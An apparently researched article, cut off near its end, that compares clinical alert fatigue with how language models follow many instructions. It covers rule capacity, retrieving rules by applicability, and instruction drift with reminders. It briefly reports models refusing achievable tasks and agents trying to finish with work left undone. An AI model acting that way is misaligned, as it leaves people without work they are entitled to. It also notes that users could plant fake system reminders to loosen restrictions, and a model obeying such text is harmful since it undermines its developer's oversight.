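Even a small model from 2024 can keep track of dozens of rules if they are simple enough. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) asked GPT-4o mini to replace certain words with others in a meaningless text, and it handled about 37 replacement rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. At that rate, a long text would still usually contain a mistake. The number of rules a model can follow also depends on how difficult they are, just as the number of reminders a doctor can act on depends on whether they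 ask for a signature or a difficult conversation.

Rules can also interfere with each other. Vasileva's program rejected about 98% of random sets of twelve constraints as impossible, so the remaining sets were unusually compatible. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, did not screen their combinations, arguing that nobody screens real prompts either. As they went from one instruction to twenty, the share that models followed fell from about 96% to 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 20% for GPT-5 mini. Some of that fall was unavoidable because some instructions contradicted each other, such as limits of at most 50 words and at least 150. But about 12% of the pairs that a model could have satisfied together also failed more often than their separate rates predicted. (The confidence interval given, 4.6% to 11.6%, suggests that the true share is somewhat lower.) Requests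 for output in JSON, a strict data format, caused the most trouble. Treating rules as independent is therefore reasonable when somebody has checked them for compatibility, but probably too optimistic for a prompt that several teams have added to over a year.

Lengthening a prompt does not necessarily make a model less likely to follow an instruction in it. Many programmers keep a file of instructions that a coding agent reads at the start of each session, and they often advise each other to keep it short. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) ran 1,650 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, most of them with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The file told the agent to begin every function it wrote or changed with a particular comment. Without the file, the agent never added this comment in 1,669 functions. With the file, compliance did not detectably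 differ between 25 lines and 500, and the analysis gave odds of at least ten to one that length had no effect. The instruction's position in the file made no detectable difference either.

This doesn't contradict Eliav, which counted an essay as a success only if it broke no rules. McMillan tested whether an agent kept following one trivial rule as the text around it grew, and did not measure compliance with the rest of the file. An agent could keep adding the comment while neglecting more demanding instructions a few lines below. Compliance also fell as an agent wrote more functions within a session, which reflects drift rather than the file's length.

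### Newer models

Models released since these experiments are better at meeting many requirements, at least when each requirement applies to a single section of a document. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on drafting documents with up to 80 requirements. Most requirements applied to only one section, such as writing the history section in German. On these documents, Kimi K3 scored 0.95, GPT-5.6 Sol 0.94 and Claude Fable 5 0.88, where 1 means that the document met every requirement. Adding requirements to other sections barely lowered the strongest models' scores for a given section, but it steadily lowered those of GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model.

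When the constraints applied to the whole document, the same three models scored only 0.84, 0.66 and 0.65, although these tasks had far fewer constraints. A system prompt is more like these harder tasks, since most of its rules apply to the whole reply. The scores are also averages over constraints, so a document can score well and still break several. For example, a document with 50 constraints and a score of 0.92 breaks about four. None of these rule-counting experiments includes models as recent as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which may well be able to follow more rules.

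*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models in conditions closer to ordinary use, with constraints spread over a conversation of up to ten user turns. The 14 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, met all format constraints in 33.4% of tasks with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. Unlike in Vasileva's data, the success rate per constraint stayed roughly level, but three constraints may be too few to show a decline. Letting the models reason before answering helped considerably, raising Qwen3.5 27B from 22.3% to 37.6%. As with REFLECT, this improvement took several times as much compute, with replies growing from about 700 tokens to more than 5,000.

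### Rules about format and principles about values

Most of these experiments count words, sentences and keywords, because a program can check them. Developers care more about principles such as honesty, and about whether a reply suits its audience. Xu and colleagues tested both kinds of requirement, and their models met 90.6% of those about matters such as tone, persona and scope, but 37.5% of format constraints. If that holds more widely, the results on format understate how well models follow principles.

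Even so, small failure rates add up across requirements. The tasks about tone and scope had 6.8 requirements on average, and the models met all of them in 53.0% to 76.5% of tasks. If failures were independent, the rate would be 51%, so they seem to cluster somewhat in the same tasks, which leaves more tasks with every requirement met. With 15 to 20 requirements, the models met all of them in only 28.3% of tasks on average.

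These figures depend on other models as judges, which can overestimate how often instructions are followed. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) scored the same kind of format task with a program and with GPT-4o. With five instructions, 57.4% of replies followed them all according to the program, and 81.5% according to GPT-4o. With ten, the figures were 21.3% and 65.7%. A modest error per instruction can produce this gap. If failures are independent, the ten-instruction scores correspond to about 86% and 96% of individual instructions followed. A judge that misses one failure in every ten instructions therefore triples the share of replies scored as following all ten, and hides much of the decline that the experiment was meant to measure.

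GPT-4o is an old model, and it was judging details such as letter case and punctuation, which language models have trouble detecting. More recent judges still disagree with each other. When Xu and colleagues had three of them score the same replies, a model's score shifted by 7.1 percentage points on average depending on the judge, though the ranking of models hardly changed. Claude Opus 4.6 came first on the requirements about tone and scope, but it had also written them, helped select the tasks and served as one of the judges. A developer can reasonably use such scores to compare two prompts under the same judge, but they are a poor basis for telling a client that an assistant follows its principles 90% of the time.

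### Is this alert fatigue?

Doctors and models both do worse as guidance accumulates, so the experiments support the clinical advice to limit how much a recipient has to handle at once. But the clinical and model studies measure different things. Ancker's team counted how often clinicians accepted a reminder, which mostly reflects whether they were willing to act on it. A doctor who closes a vaccine reminder, for example, could have ordered the vaccine. Vasileva's programs measured whether a model managed to follow its instructions, and many of the failures were near misses, such as 48 words where the task required 50. On a constraint against repeating any word, models scored 78.6% with partial credit and 28.4% without it, so they were evidently trying to comply. The closest clinical equivalent would be the error rate among doctors who accept an alert and then have to carry out six other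 recommendations in the same visit.

Fatigue also builds up over time. In Murad's study, the alerts doctors had received over the previous 90 days predicted their responses. The models in these experiments started each task with no such history, so of Ancker's two mechanisms, the results resemble overload rather than desensitisation. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 came closest to unwillingness when they refused to attempt about half of the achievable tasks they failed, perhaps because they misjudged difficult combinations as impossible.

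The difference affects how many rules a developer should include. On Ancker's figures, once a clinician has about three reminders in a visit, another one lowers the total number that she accepts. Vasileva's curve gives a different answer for models. The expected number of constraints met is

*k* × 0.72 × 0.922^(*k* − 1)

which is about 2.3 with four constraints, 3.3 with eight and 3.5 with twelve, where it peaks. Up to twelve, then, an extra rule still adds slightly to the total, even as the chance of following all of them almost vanishes. If the rules are independent improvements, such as a friendlier tone and a link to the refund form, a developer might accept that trade. If one of them forbids giving medical advice, the developer needs to know how often that particular rule fails, and every addition makes it a little more likely to.

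In most of these tests, every rule applied to every reply, but an airline's assistant with forty rules may need only two of them to answer a question about baggage. McMillan's result suggests that the other thirty-eight might have little effect on how well the model follows one very simple rule, but he did not test rules that the model has to recognise as irrelevant.

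## Is it better to supply only the rules that apply?

Hospitals face this question because most of their alerts don't call for a change of treatment. In *Identification of Medication Prescription Errors and Factors of Clinical Relevance*, a study of 314 inpatients in Switzerland, two commercial programs produced an average of 15.5 alerts per patient, while experts who reviewed the same patients recommended an average of 0.8 treatment changes. Even if every recommendation matched an alert, only about one alert in twenty would have led to a change. The experts relied on facts such as other illnesses and laboratory results in about 70% of their decisions.

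Of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, 18 examined ways to reduce alert fatigue. The common methods were grading alerts by severity, switching off the less serious ones, and adding patient data to the conditions that trigger them. Only five of the 44 studies measured patient outcomes.

### Grading alerts and switching them off

*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two American hospitals that used the same service to check for drug interactions. The first displayed alerts differently according to severity and blocked the most dangerous orders, while the second displayed all alerts the same way. Across 71,350 alerts over a year, clinicians complied with 29% at the first hospital and 10% at the second.

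Clinicians at the first hospital accepted all of the most severe alerts, compared with 34% at the second, but a hard stop leaves them little choice. The acceptance rates for moderately severe alerts, 29% and 10%, are more informative. Grading the alerts may well have helped, although the hospitals also had different staff and patients.

Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore went further in January 2014 and switched off all drug interaction alerts of intermediate severity. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before with the five months after. The share of drug orders that triggered any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%. Among orders with a single alert, clinicians accepted 3.9% of interaction alerts, up from 2.1%.

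This near doubling may not reflect any change in behaviour, because removing the alerts that clinicians accept least raises the overall acceptance rate. Clinicians accepted 398 of 19,217 interaction alerts (2.1%) before the change and 175 of 4,461 (3.9%) afterwards. If 4,461 of the earlier alerts were severe and clinicians already accepted 3.9% of them, they would have accepted 223 of the other 14,756 (1.5%), which is plausible. The researchers could not separate severe alerts from the others in the earlier period, and they acknowledge that acceptance of severe alerts may not have changed.

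Clinicians' responses to other kinds of alert are a better test of whether the change freed up attention. They accepted 7.7% of duplicate-drug warnings both before and after the change, and the share of allergy warnings they accepted fell from 21.4% to 17.9%. This counts against the overload explanation, though clinicians still saw an alert on about one order in six, which may have been too many for them to notice the improvement.

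The strongest evidence for filtering comes from a trial in nine Dutch intensive care units. The units began with their usual practice and switched, in random order, to software that showed only the drug interactions experts considered high-risk in intensive care. Among 9,887 patients, the switch reduced the number of high-risk drug combinations given by 12% (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%). Four of the nine units had no interaction alerts before the switch, so part of the effect may come from introducing alerts rather than filtering them. This result measures which drugs patients received, so it does not show how much harm the software prevented.

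Severity grades are of limited use because they describe a pair of drugs, not the patient taking them. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* notes that the companies that supply interaction databases have no patient details, so they grade a generic situation. At the large teaching hospital studied in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 "very severe" alerts. The software raised false alarms because it ignored facts such as the patient's heart tracing and used too long a time window when deciding whether drugs overlapped. One pair of blood thinners produced about half of the alerts.

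### Adding the patient to the trigger

*Evaluation of Context-Specific Alerts for Potassium-Increasing Drug-Drug Interactions* describes a hospital's change to its software alerts for pairs of drugs that can raise potassium to a dangerous level. At first, the software labeled every such pair absolutely contraindicated. After the change, it checked the patient's recent potassium result and then gave the same warning, advised the doctor to monitor potassium, or showed no alert.

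The number of alerts fell by 92.8%, and acceptance rose from 5.7% to 86.5%, but the definition of acceptance also changed. Before, an alert counted as accepted only if the doctor avoided prescribing the combination. Afterwards, a monitoring alert counted as accepted if the doctor measured the patient's potassium, which doctors may have been doing anyway. The study found no significant change in dangerously high potassium, but the confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.17 to 6.9, so either a large increase or a large decrease is possible.

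Other projects have made smaller changes with encouraging results. One, cited in *Designing and evaluating contextualized drug–drug interaction algorithms* (Chou, Boyce and colleagues, 2021), made 30% of its interaction alerts more specific and suppressed another 17%, after which the override rate fell from 93.9% to 46.8%. Chou's group wrote more specific rules for eight drug pairs whose alerts doctors often overrode. For warfarin with an antidepressant, for instance, the rule considers the patient's age and any history of stomach ulcers or bleeding. When the group ran the rules on three months of past records, the number of interrupting alerts fell by more than half. No doctor saw these alerts, so the test can't show whether doctors would have responded better.

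These rules need facts that may be missing from the record. Chou's group had to leave out one branch about adrenaline used in dentistry and skin or plastic surgery, because their database did not link a drug to the reason for giving it. *Barriers to Adoption of Tailored Drug-Drug Interaction Clinical Decision Support* (Zhang, Gephart and colleagues, 2023) reports that few health systems have adopted such rules, even though the developers promoted them widely.

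### Letting the clinician ask

Hospitals can also avoid irrelevant messages by showing information only when a clinician asks for it. An infobutton is a small icon beside an item in the patient's record, such as a drug or a test result. When a clinician clicks it, the software uses that item and details about the patient to find suitable reference material.

*Usability and Acceptance of the Librarian Infobutton Tailoring Environment* cites studies in which clinicians raised about one question for every two patients and left more than 60% of those questions unanswered. At that rate, a doctor who sees 300 patients a month would have 150 questions and leave more than 90 unanswered. Yet Cook, Teixeira and colleagues (2016), in *Context-sensitive decision support (infobuttons) in electronic health records*, found that potential users clicked infobuttons between 0.3 and 7.4 times a month. None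 of the 17 studies they reviewed isolated the effect on patients.

Clinicians who do click usually find what they need. In three of the studies, they answered their question in more than 69% of sessions. *Effectiveness of topic-specific infobuttons*, a randomised trial with 90 clinicians, compared links to the specific topic with links to a general overview. The specific links cut the average search time from 43 seconds to 35.5, but clinicians in both groups reported success in nearly nine sessions out of ten.

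Some developers give a model a searchable library of rules and let it choose when to search. This could share the infobutton's main weakness, because the model won't search for a rule unless something suggests that one exists. In the experiments below, a program avoids this problem by selecting guidance for every input.

### Why similar text is often the wrong rule

Programs that retrieve text for a language model usually choose it by similarity. An encoder, itself a small language model, turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. For an input with vector *x* and a passage with vector *c*,

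similarity = (*x* · *c*) / (|*x*| × |*c*|)

The program adds the highest-scoring passages to the prompt, often five or ten of them.

Retrieving text by its similarity to the question works well for factual questions, because a passage that answers a question about Lisbon airport is probably about Lisbon airport. But a rule applies only when its condition holds, which may have little to do with its topic. Suppose an airline's assistant has a rule against discussing current weather. A passenger's question about whether her ticket covers a hotel after a weather delay resembles the rule, but the rule doesn't apply. Another passenger asks whether it is safe to set off for the airport now. He doesn't mention the weather, but an answer might well break the rule.

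*Beyond Similarity* (Sun, Xu and Li, 2026) gives an example from Wikipedia, whose policy requires a neutral point of view. An editor has flagged a sentence that calls Hamas a militant organisation. The policy passage most similar to the sentence is about describing political movements, but the rule that governs it is about stating disputed descriptions in Wikipedia's own voice. That rule would apply just as well to a disputed claim about a diet.

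### Task-Aligned Retrieval

Sun and colleagues propose a method called Task-Aligned Retrieval, which selects rules by applicability.

1. *Extract the rules.* Before the system is used, a language model finds the passages in a document that tell people what to do and splits them into rules with one condition and one action each. It rewrites vague conditions so that they can be checked. "The text is biased" becomes a test of whether the sentence makes an evaluative claim in the author's voice without attributing it to anyone. The model also merges duplicates and flags conflicts, and a program checks that each rule matches a passage in the source.
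2. *Judge each condition.* When an input arrives, a model called the matcher considers one rule at a time and answers yes or no to whether the input satisfies the rule's condition. It doesn't see the action, because Sun's group found that appealing actions biased its answers.
3. *Pass on the actions.* The model that does the task receives the input and the actions of the matched rules, without their conditions.

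The matcher can judge whether a condition such as "states a disputed claim as fact" applies, which a hospital's drug-interaction software could not do with a list of product codes.

The main test used 107 sentences that Wikipedia editors had reported for breaching the neutrality policy. Each came with an editor's description of the problem, and the model had to rewrite the sentence. The policy's 15,000 words yielded 119 rules. Another language model judged whether each rewrite fixed the breach. Two people who checked 40 cases ranked the methods in the same order.

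| Guidance in the prompt | Violations fixed, DeepSeek-V4 | Violations fixed, Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 6.5% |
| Similar passages (best of four settings) | 60.8% | 58.9% |
| All rules | 63.5% | 62.6% |
| Matched rules only | 68.2% | 64.5% |

Most of the improvement comes from having any guidance at all. The gap between supplying all the rules and supplying only the matched ones is just five sentences out of 107 for DeepSeek-V4, and two for Qwen. Even if the matched rules fixed five extra sentences for DeepSeek-V4 and lost none, a result that lopsided would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The comparison also has a small discrepancy, since the results list 131 rules in the all-rules condition instead of 119.

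The evidence against choosing rules by similarity is stronger. Sun's group gave Qwen rules from the same list, and it fixed 54.2% of violations when the rules were chosen by similarity and 64.5% when they were chosen by applicability. The applicability matcher supplied more rules, an average of 33 compared with 21, but retrieving more passages by similarity had not reliably helped. The wording of the matcher's question may also matter. When a model judged whether each rule was *relevant* to the sentence, DeepSeek-V4 fixed 63.6% of violations, about the same as with every rule in the prompt.

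The versions with more fixes preserved the original content somewhat less well. On a five-point scale for preserving facts, DeepSeek-V4 scored 4.70 with no guidance, 4.24 with all the rules and 4.13 with the matched ones. A model given only instructions to change a sentence may change too much of it.

### Where matching helps less

The second test measured how well the models followed Python's official style guide, which yielded 127 rules, while solving 164 short programming problems. A style checker gave DeepSeek-V4's code 9.12 out of 10 with no rules, 9.21 with the best similarity setting, 9.32 with all the rules and 9.36 with the matched ones. There was little room to improve, and similarity works better here because a style rule about imports looks a lot like code that imports something.

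The third, harder test had 156 problems about whether basketball teams' trades, signings and other transactions were allowed under the NBA's labour agreement, which yielded 195 rules. An answer counted as correct only if it also identified the offending transaction and the team responsible. The table shows DeepSeek-V4's results.

| Guidance in the prompt | All problems | One transaction | Two transactions | Three or more |
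|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.9% | 54.1% | 43.5% | 15.4% |
| All rules | 39.7% | 50.8% | 39.1% | 15.4% |
| Similar passages (best setting overall) | 43.6% | 49.2% | 46.4% | 23.1% |
| Matched rules only | 44.2% | 65.6% | 36.2% | 15.4% |

The matched rules helped noticeably on problems with one transaction. On problems with two, the model did worse than with no rules, though by only five problems out of 69. Sun and colleagues think the main difficulty in these cases shifts from finding the right rules to working out how several rules interact. The matcher might also contribute. It judges each rule separately against the original input, so it could miss a rule whose condition becomes true only after another rule has been applied, such as a limit that a team reaches because of its first trade.

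### Writing guidance for the case

Retrieval can only find existing guidance. *SPRI* (Zhan, Azmat and colleagues, 2025) instead has a language model write principles for each input. A second model criticises the draft principles, the first revises them, and the final version guides the answer. On a task that required specialist knowledge, these principles worked about as well as ones written by experts.

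Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to cultural norms in *NORMCRAFT*. If a user asks for advice about sunscreen in a country where people dress modestly, a good answer might also mention clothing. The researchers trained one model to write the norms that apply to a situation, using 1,290 examples based on 610 norms from 124 countries and regions. The examples included situations where someone follows a norm, breaks it or has not yet acted. A separate model, whose weights they did not change, then answers the user with those norms in its prompt.

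The table shows, for each test, how often the answers reflected at least one norm from the reference answers. The answers came from Qwen3.5-4B, a small model.

| Guidance for the answering model | SafeWorld (483 questions) | CultureBank (1,885 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 81.3% |
| Three norms retrieved by similarity | 49.1% | 50.1% |
| Norms written by an untrained model shown three examples | 74.1% | 74.9% |
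| Norms written by the trained model | 76.8% | 81.6% |

The retrieved norms did not help on SafeWorld and made results much worse on CultureBank. This is not a fair test of retrieval in general, because the store held only norms from the training examples and may often have lacked the right one. But it shows what can happen when a program always returns three items, even when none of them fits. The small model seems to have followed the irrelevant norms instead of saying what it would otherwise have said, much like the medical system that refused harmless requests because of an irrelevant drug check.

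Training the norm writer may not have been necessary. Two people scored answers to 50 of the SafeWorld questions without knowing which system had produced them. Answers scored 75% with norms from an untrained writer given three examples, 73% with norms from the trained writer, and 51% without guidance. Stronger answering models tended to gain less from the norms. On a multiple-choice test of social knowledge, the largest, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 99.3% by itself and 98.9% with the written norms.

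A drawback of guidance that a model writes at inference time, for a developer with a constitution, is that nobody has approved it. Task-Aligned Retrieval links each rule to the passage it came from, so the airline can check why its assistant refused to discuss a storm. If a model wrote the rule just before using it, the airline can read it only afterwards and may find that it never wanted such a rule.

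A developer can also retrieve examples of behaviour. *Leveraging RAG for Training-Free Alignment of LLMs* describes RAG-Pref, which adds examples of both preferred and dispreferred responses to the prompt. Across five models, RAG-Pref made agents better at refusing attackers' harmful requests and improved results on more general tests of human preferences. The dispreferred examples may help by showing the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. But an example doesn't include the condition under which it applies, so the model has to infer which feature of the old case matters in the new one.

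### A missed rule against an irrelevant one

The value of a matcher depends on two error rates. Its sensitivity is the share of applicable rules that it finds, and its specificity is the share of inapplicable rules that it correctly leaves out. If *n* of *N* rules apply, then on average

rules returned = sensitivity × *n* + (1 − specificity) × (*N* − *n*)

Suppose 5 of the 119 neutrality rules apply to a sentence, and the matcher has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%. On average, it finds 4.75 of the applicable rules and wrongly returns 11.4 of the other 114. The model receives about 16 rules, of which about 5 apply. Most of the list is irrelevant because so few of the rules apply, even though the matcher is correct at least 90% of the time on every rule. Drug interaction alerts have the same problem, since most pairs of drugs that could interact do not harm a given patient.

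| Method | Rules in the prompt | Irrelevant rules | Chance that at least one applicable rule is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply all 119 | 119 | 114 | 0% |
| Matcher, 90% specificity | 16.2 | 11.4 | 23% |
| Matcher, 99% specificity | 5.9 | 1.1 | 23% |

The last column assumes that the matcher's misses are independent, so the chance of finding all five applicable rules is 0.95⁵, or 77%. In nearly a quarter of cases, the model is missing at least one rule it should follow. Better specificity shortens the list but doesn't reduce these misses. A stricter matcher would probably miss more, because a matcher that selects fewer rules overall tends to select fewer applicable ones too.

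Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the cost of each error. Let *m* be the cost of a missing rule and *c* the cost of an irrelevant one. Compared with supplying everything, the matcher with 90% specificity removes 102.6 irrelevant rules and loses 0.25 applicable ones, so it is better if

102.6 × *c* > 0.25 × *m*

which means that a missing rule must cost less than about 410 times as much as an irrelevant one. That sounds like an easy condition to meet, but irrelevant rules may cost very little. In the neutrality test, DeepSeek-V4 fixed about 31 percentage points more violations with all the rules than with none, so suppose that a missing rule lowers the chance of success by 30 points. The matcher then comes out ahead only if each irrelevant rule lowers it by more than about 0.07 points. A hundred irrelevant rules would have to cost more than seven points between them.

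Nobody has measured well how much irrelevant rules hurt, because the experiments on the number of rules mostly used rules that all applied. The result of adding five sentences in the neutrality test suggests that irrelevant rules do some harm, but that result is fragile.

### The case for supplying everything

The model experiments therefore support choosing rules by applicability instead of similarity fairly well, but they only weakly support leaving rules out when the whole list fits in the prompt. The Dutch trial provides stronger evidence for filtering in clinical settings, but this may not fully carry over to models, because a model with fixed weights can't learn over months to ignore its guidance as a doctor can.

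Task-Aligned Retrieval matches rules to inputs by judging every rule separately for each input, so the neutrality policy requires 119 judgements before the model starts its response. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this extra computation, which a shorter final prompt only partly offsets. They also accept that matching adds little when there are few enough rules to fit comfortably in the prompt. That number might be higher for newer models that keep track of more requirements, though the increase can't be estimated from DeepSeek-V4 or Qwen3-30B.

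A matcher also checks only the input, but whether many principles apply depends on the reply. A rule against quoting song lyrics applies if the model is about to quote some, which might happen when a user asks for help with a wedding speech. In the airline's case, a passenger's question about whether her flight will leave on time breaks no rule, but a reply that mentions the storm would. Hospital software can check an order after the doctor enters it. A developer could similarly run the matcher on the model's draft, which would combine matching with the kind of self-review that Bell and colleagues tested.

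A sensible compromise is to decide how to supply each rule by how much harm missing it would do. The airline could keep its few serious rules in every prompt, such as never promising a refund that the policy doesn't allow, and use a matcher to select from the hundred or so rules about baggage sizes and seat changes. This resembles grading alerts by severity, except that severity determines whether a rule is always present, instead of how prominently an alert appears. To find out what the matcher misses, the airline could rerun a sample of conversations with the full list of rules and read the ones where the replies differ.

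## When should a reminder come, and what should it say?

Even if the airline keeps its few serious rules in every prompt, the model may follow them less closely as the conversation grows. Researchers call this decline over a long conversation or task instruction drift. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent whose system prompt requires it to run the tests after every edit. The agent does so at first, but after 20 actions, with file contents and search results piling up in the conversation, it stops, although the instruction is still in its prompt.

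Developers can counter drift with reminders, but they have to decide when to send them and what to put in them.

### Why instructions may fade

The usual explanation involves attention, the calculation that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. For every new token, the model computes a score *s* for each earlier token and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

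weight of token *i* = exp(*s*ᵢ) / (exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + …)

Because the total is fixed, new text competes with the system prompt. Suppose the prompt has *m* tokens, the conversation has *n*, and a prompt token gets *r* times the weight of a conversation token on average. Then

prompt's share of attention = *r* × *m* / (*r* × *m* + *n*)

For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, as the conversation grows from 1,000 to 20,000 tokens, the prompt's share falls from 50% to about 5% with *r* = 1, and from 91% to 33% with *r* = 10. Real models run many such calculations in parallel, and a token's weight is not the same as its influence on the reply, so this only shows how fading could happen.

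*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) summarises the research behind this explanation. Li and colleagues (2024) found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation and suggested that decaying attention contributes to it. Patel and colleagues (2026) argue that models lack executive control, the ability to focus harder on a task as distractions increase. A model with such control would raise *r* in the formula as *n* grew.

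Dilution can't be the whole explanation, because short reminders would then do almost nothing. If all tokens count equally, adding a 50-token reminder to the 20,000-token conversation raises the instructions' share from 4.8% to 5.0%. Yet repeating instructions can help a lot. In MMMT-IF, an experiment Kutomanov describes, models answered questions about images for up to 20 turns while requirements about the form of the answers accumulated. The models met 81% of the requirements at the first turn and 64% at the twentieth. Repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised the share they met by 22.3 percentage points on average, so the models could follow many of the requirements they had been breaking.

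Even a vague reminder can work when the instruction is close by. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) gave models a formatting constraint and an unrelated problem to solve. In the version with a reminder, a heading marked the constraint as important, and the prompt ended with "Remember to follow ALL of my formatting instructions above." According to Kutomanov, compliance in many cases returned to 90–100%. The heading and the closing sentence always appeared together, so the experiment can't show which helped.

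### Constraints over 50 turns

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent measurements of drift. It uses constraints from real conversations, such as "Don't use any pronouns", in 1,400 simulated conversations of 50 turns each. An imagined person asks questions that fit their day, and each reply must satisfy all the constraints in force at that turn. The table shows how much the share of successful replies fell between the first turn and the last.

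| How the user gave the constraints | Average of 11 models | Best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One in the first turn | 26% | 12% or less |
| Three in the first turn | 38% | 25% |
| One at a time, up to three | 63% | 40% |
| A random mixture of adding and replacing | 27% | 9% |

The 63% partly reflects a harder task, since the model has one constraint at the start and three at the end. But even with the same three constraints, models did worse when they arrived one at a time than when they all came in the first turn. Canaverde and colleagues suspect that models have trouble retaining the earlier constraints or working out how the new ones fit with them.

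When the user replaced a constraint with a new one, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, even at turn 41. A long conversation therefore doesn't prevent a model from following a new instruction, which is encouraging for reminders. Accuracy then fell faster than it had after the first turn, possibly because the model imitated the many earlier replies written under the old constraint.

Some of the drift may have occurred simply because the researchers dropped the oldest part of a conversation when it grew too long for a model, and that part could include a constraint from the first turn. This can't explain the 27% drop in the random mixture, because there the user had given every active constraint within the previous 15 turns.

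The judge, another language model, also made mistakes. In one check, it wrongly failed 11.5% of replies written to satisfy a constraint. At that rate, if the errors are independent, a perfect model would score about 88% with one constraint and 69% with three. These errors lower all the scores, but they probably don't cause the decline, since the same judge scored each turn separately. The eleven models tested were ten open-weight models and a lightweight Google model, so the most capable models may drift less.

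### Does drift level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that drift settles at a stable level, which reminders can lower. If drift instead continued indefinitely, a developer would need stronger and stronger reminders. They tested three small or medium-sized open models, mainly by having them play customers who pursue a set goal in conversation with a shop's or an airline's assistant. At each turn, they measured how far the model's next-token predictions differed from those of GPT-4.1, which served as the reference for behaviour that fits the goal. The measure, *D*, is zero when the predictions are identical.

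They then fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next:

change in *D* = *a* + *b* × *D*

If *b* is negative, *D* tends to fall when it is high and rise when it is low, so it settles where its expected change is zero, at −*a*/*b*. For example, if *a* = 10 and *b* = −0.5, *D* settles at 20, or at 18 if regular reminders lower *a* to 9.

In the experiments, *D* stayed within a fairly narrow band. Restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the estimated level at which *D* settled for the smallest Llama model from 20.4 to 17.6, and a judge's ratings of all three models rose by 0.2 to 0.6 points on a five-point scale. Some models began drifting again after the reminders.

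These results fit the theory but only weakly support it. A negative *b* would also appear if *D* varied randomly around a constant average, because an unusually high value tends to precede a lower one. Much of *D* may reflect differences in style between a small model and GPT-4.1, which would hide a gradual loss of the goal. The conversations were also short. Canaverde's models were still losing accuracy over 50 turns, and Leins and colleagues' conversations without reminders were still drifting after 28 turns. Leins's group suggests that Dongre's conversations may have levelled off because the assistant's requests kept bringing up the customer's goal.

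### Two systems that send reminders

The six triggered reminders in Anthropic's April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 include a cyber_warning, an ethics_reminder and a long_conversation_reminder. Anthropic adds the long-conversation reminder to the end of the user's message and instructs Claude to act on it only if it is relevant. Claude therefore makes the final decision on whether it applies, much as a doctor does when she overrides an alert. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 9 November, lists the same six reminders and keeps a slightly shorter version of this instruction.

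Putting reminders in the user's message creates a security problem, because a user could type a fake one. Both prompts therefore recommend caution with text in tags that claims to come from Anthropic, and they state that Anthropic will never send a reminder that loosens Claude's restrictions. If Claude follows this guidance, a fake reminder can't loosen those restrictions.

UX Magazine's opinion piece *the long conversation problem* calls the long-conversation reminder "dehumanizing surveillance". According to the piece, users could read the reminder in the log of Claude's reasoning, and it included instructions to look for flaws in their ideas and for symptoms of mental illness. This is one user's view and can't show how common the complaint is. If the description is accurate, though, conversation length was a poor trigger for those instructions. A long conversation about a tax return gives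 no reason to look for symptoms, just as a warning about pregnancy doesn't belong in the record of a patient who isn't pregnant.

Bui's OPENDEV, an open-source coding agent, has more specific triggers. After each action, eight detectors check for signs of trouble, such as a failed action that the agent hasn't retried, five or more file reads in a row, or an attempt to finish while tasks remain on its to-do list. If a detector finds one, the program inserts a short message just before the model's next decision. If the agent tries to finish early, the message lists the unfinished tasks.

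These triggers work much like those in hospital software and suit rules about procedure. A principle such as honesty has no equivalent of the to-do list, so a developer would need a classifier or a second model to detect a lapse.

Bui changed the reminders in three ways after seeing them fail. He replaced a general "try again" message with separate ones for six kinds of error. If an edit fails because a file has changed, for example, the agent now gets an instruction to reread the file and retry. He limited how often each reminder can appear, because some had fired at every step and the agent got stuck responding to them. Reminders about unfinished tasks now appear at most twice. He also switched from system messages to user messages, because the agent complied with those more often. Bui drew these lessons from development and reports no figures from a controlled comparison.

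The last of them seems to conflict with Anthropic's advice that developers send reminders as system messages. But Bui's reminders mostly restate what the user already wants, whereas Anthropic's advice is about instructions that must hold even if the user disagrees. Its documentation also recommends stating a fact and letting Claude act on it, because Claude's training makes it resist commands that seem to work against the user. One sample reminder, "The reader is on call: keep this reply under 50 words", gives both a reason and an action.

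### An experiment with five kinds of reminder

Leins and colleagues directly compared reminders with different timing and content. They had four models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B) play a student with frequent or occasional symptoms of ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. They tested six conditions and ran each combination of model, symptom frequency and condition 25 times, for a total of 1,200 conversations. Each conversation had 28 turns, 14 of them by the student.

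Every four turns, all four models rated the latest stretch of conversation on 18 symptoms, without seeing the persona's description. Their combined score could range from 0 to 54. A falling score indicated drift, because it meant the student was showing fewer symptoms.

The reminders had three kinds of content:

- *Full persona.* The model received its whole description again.
- *Generic reminder.* The model received two fixed sentences that referred it back to the persona in its system prompt.
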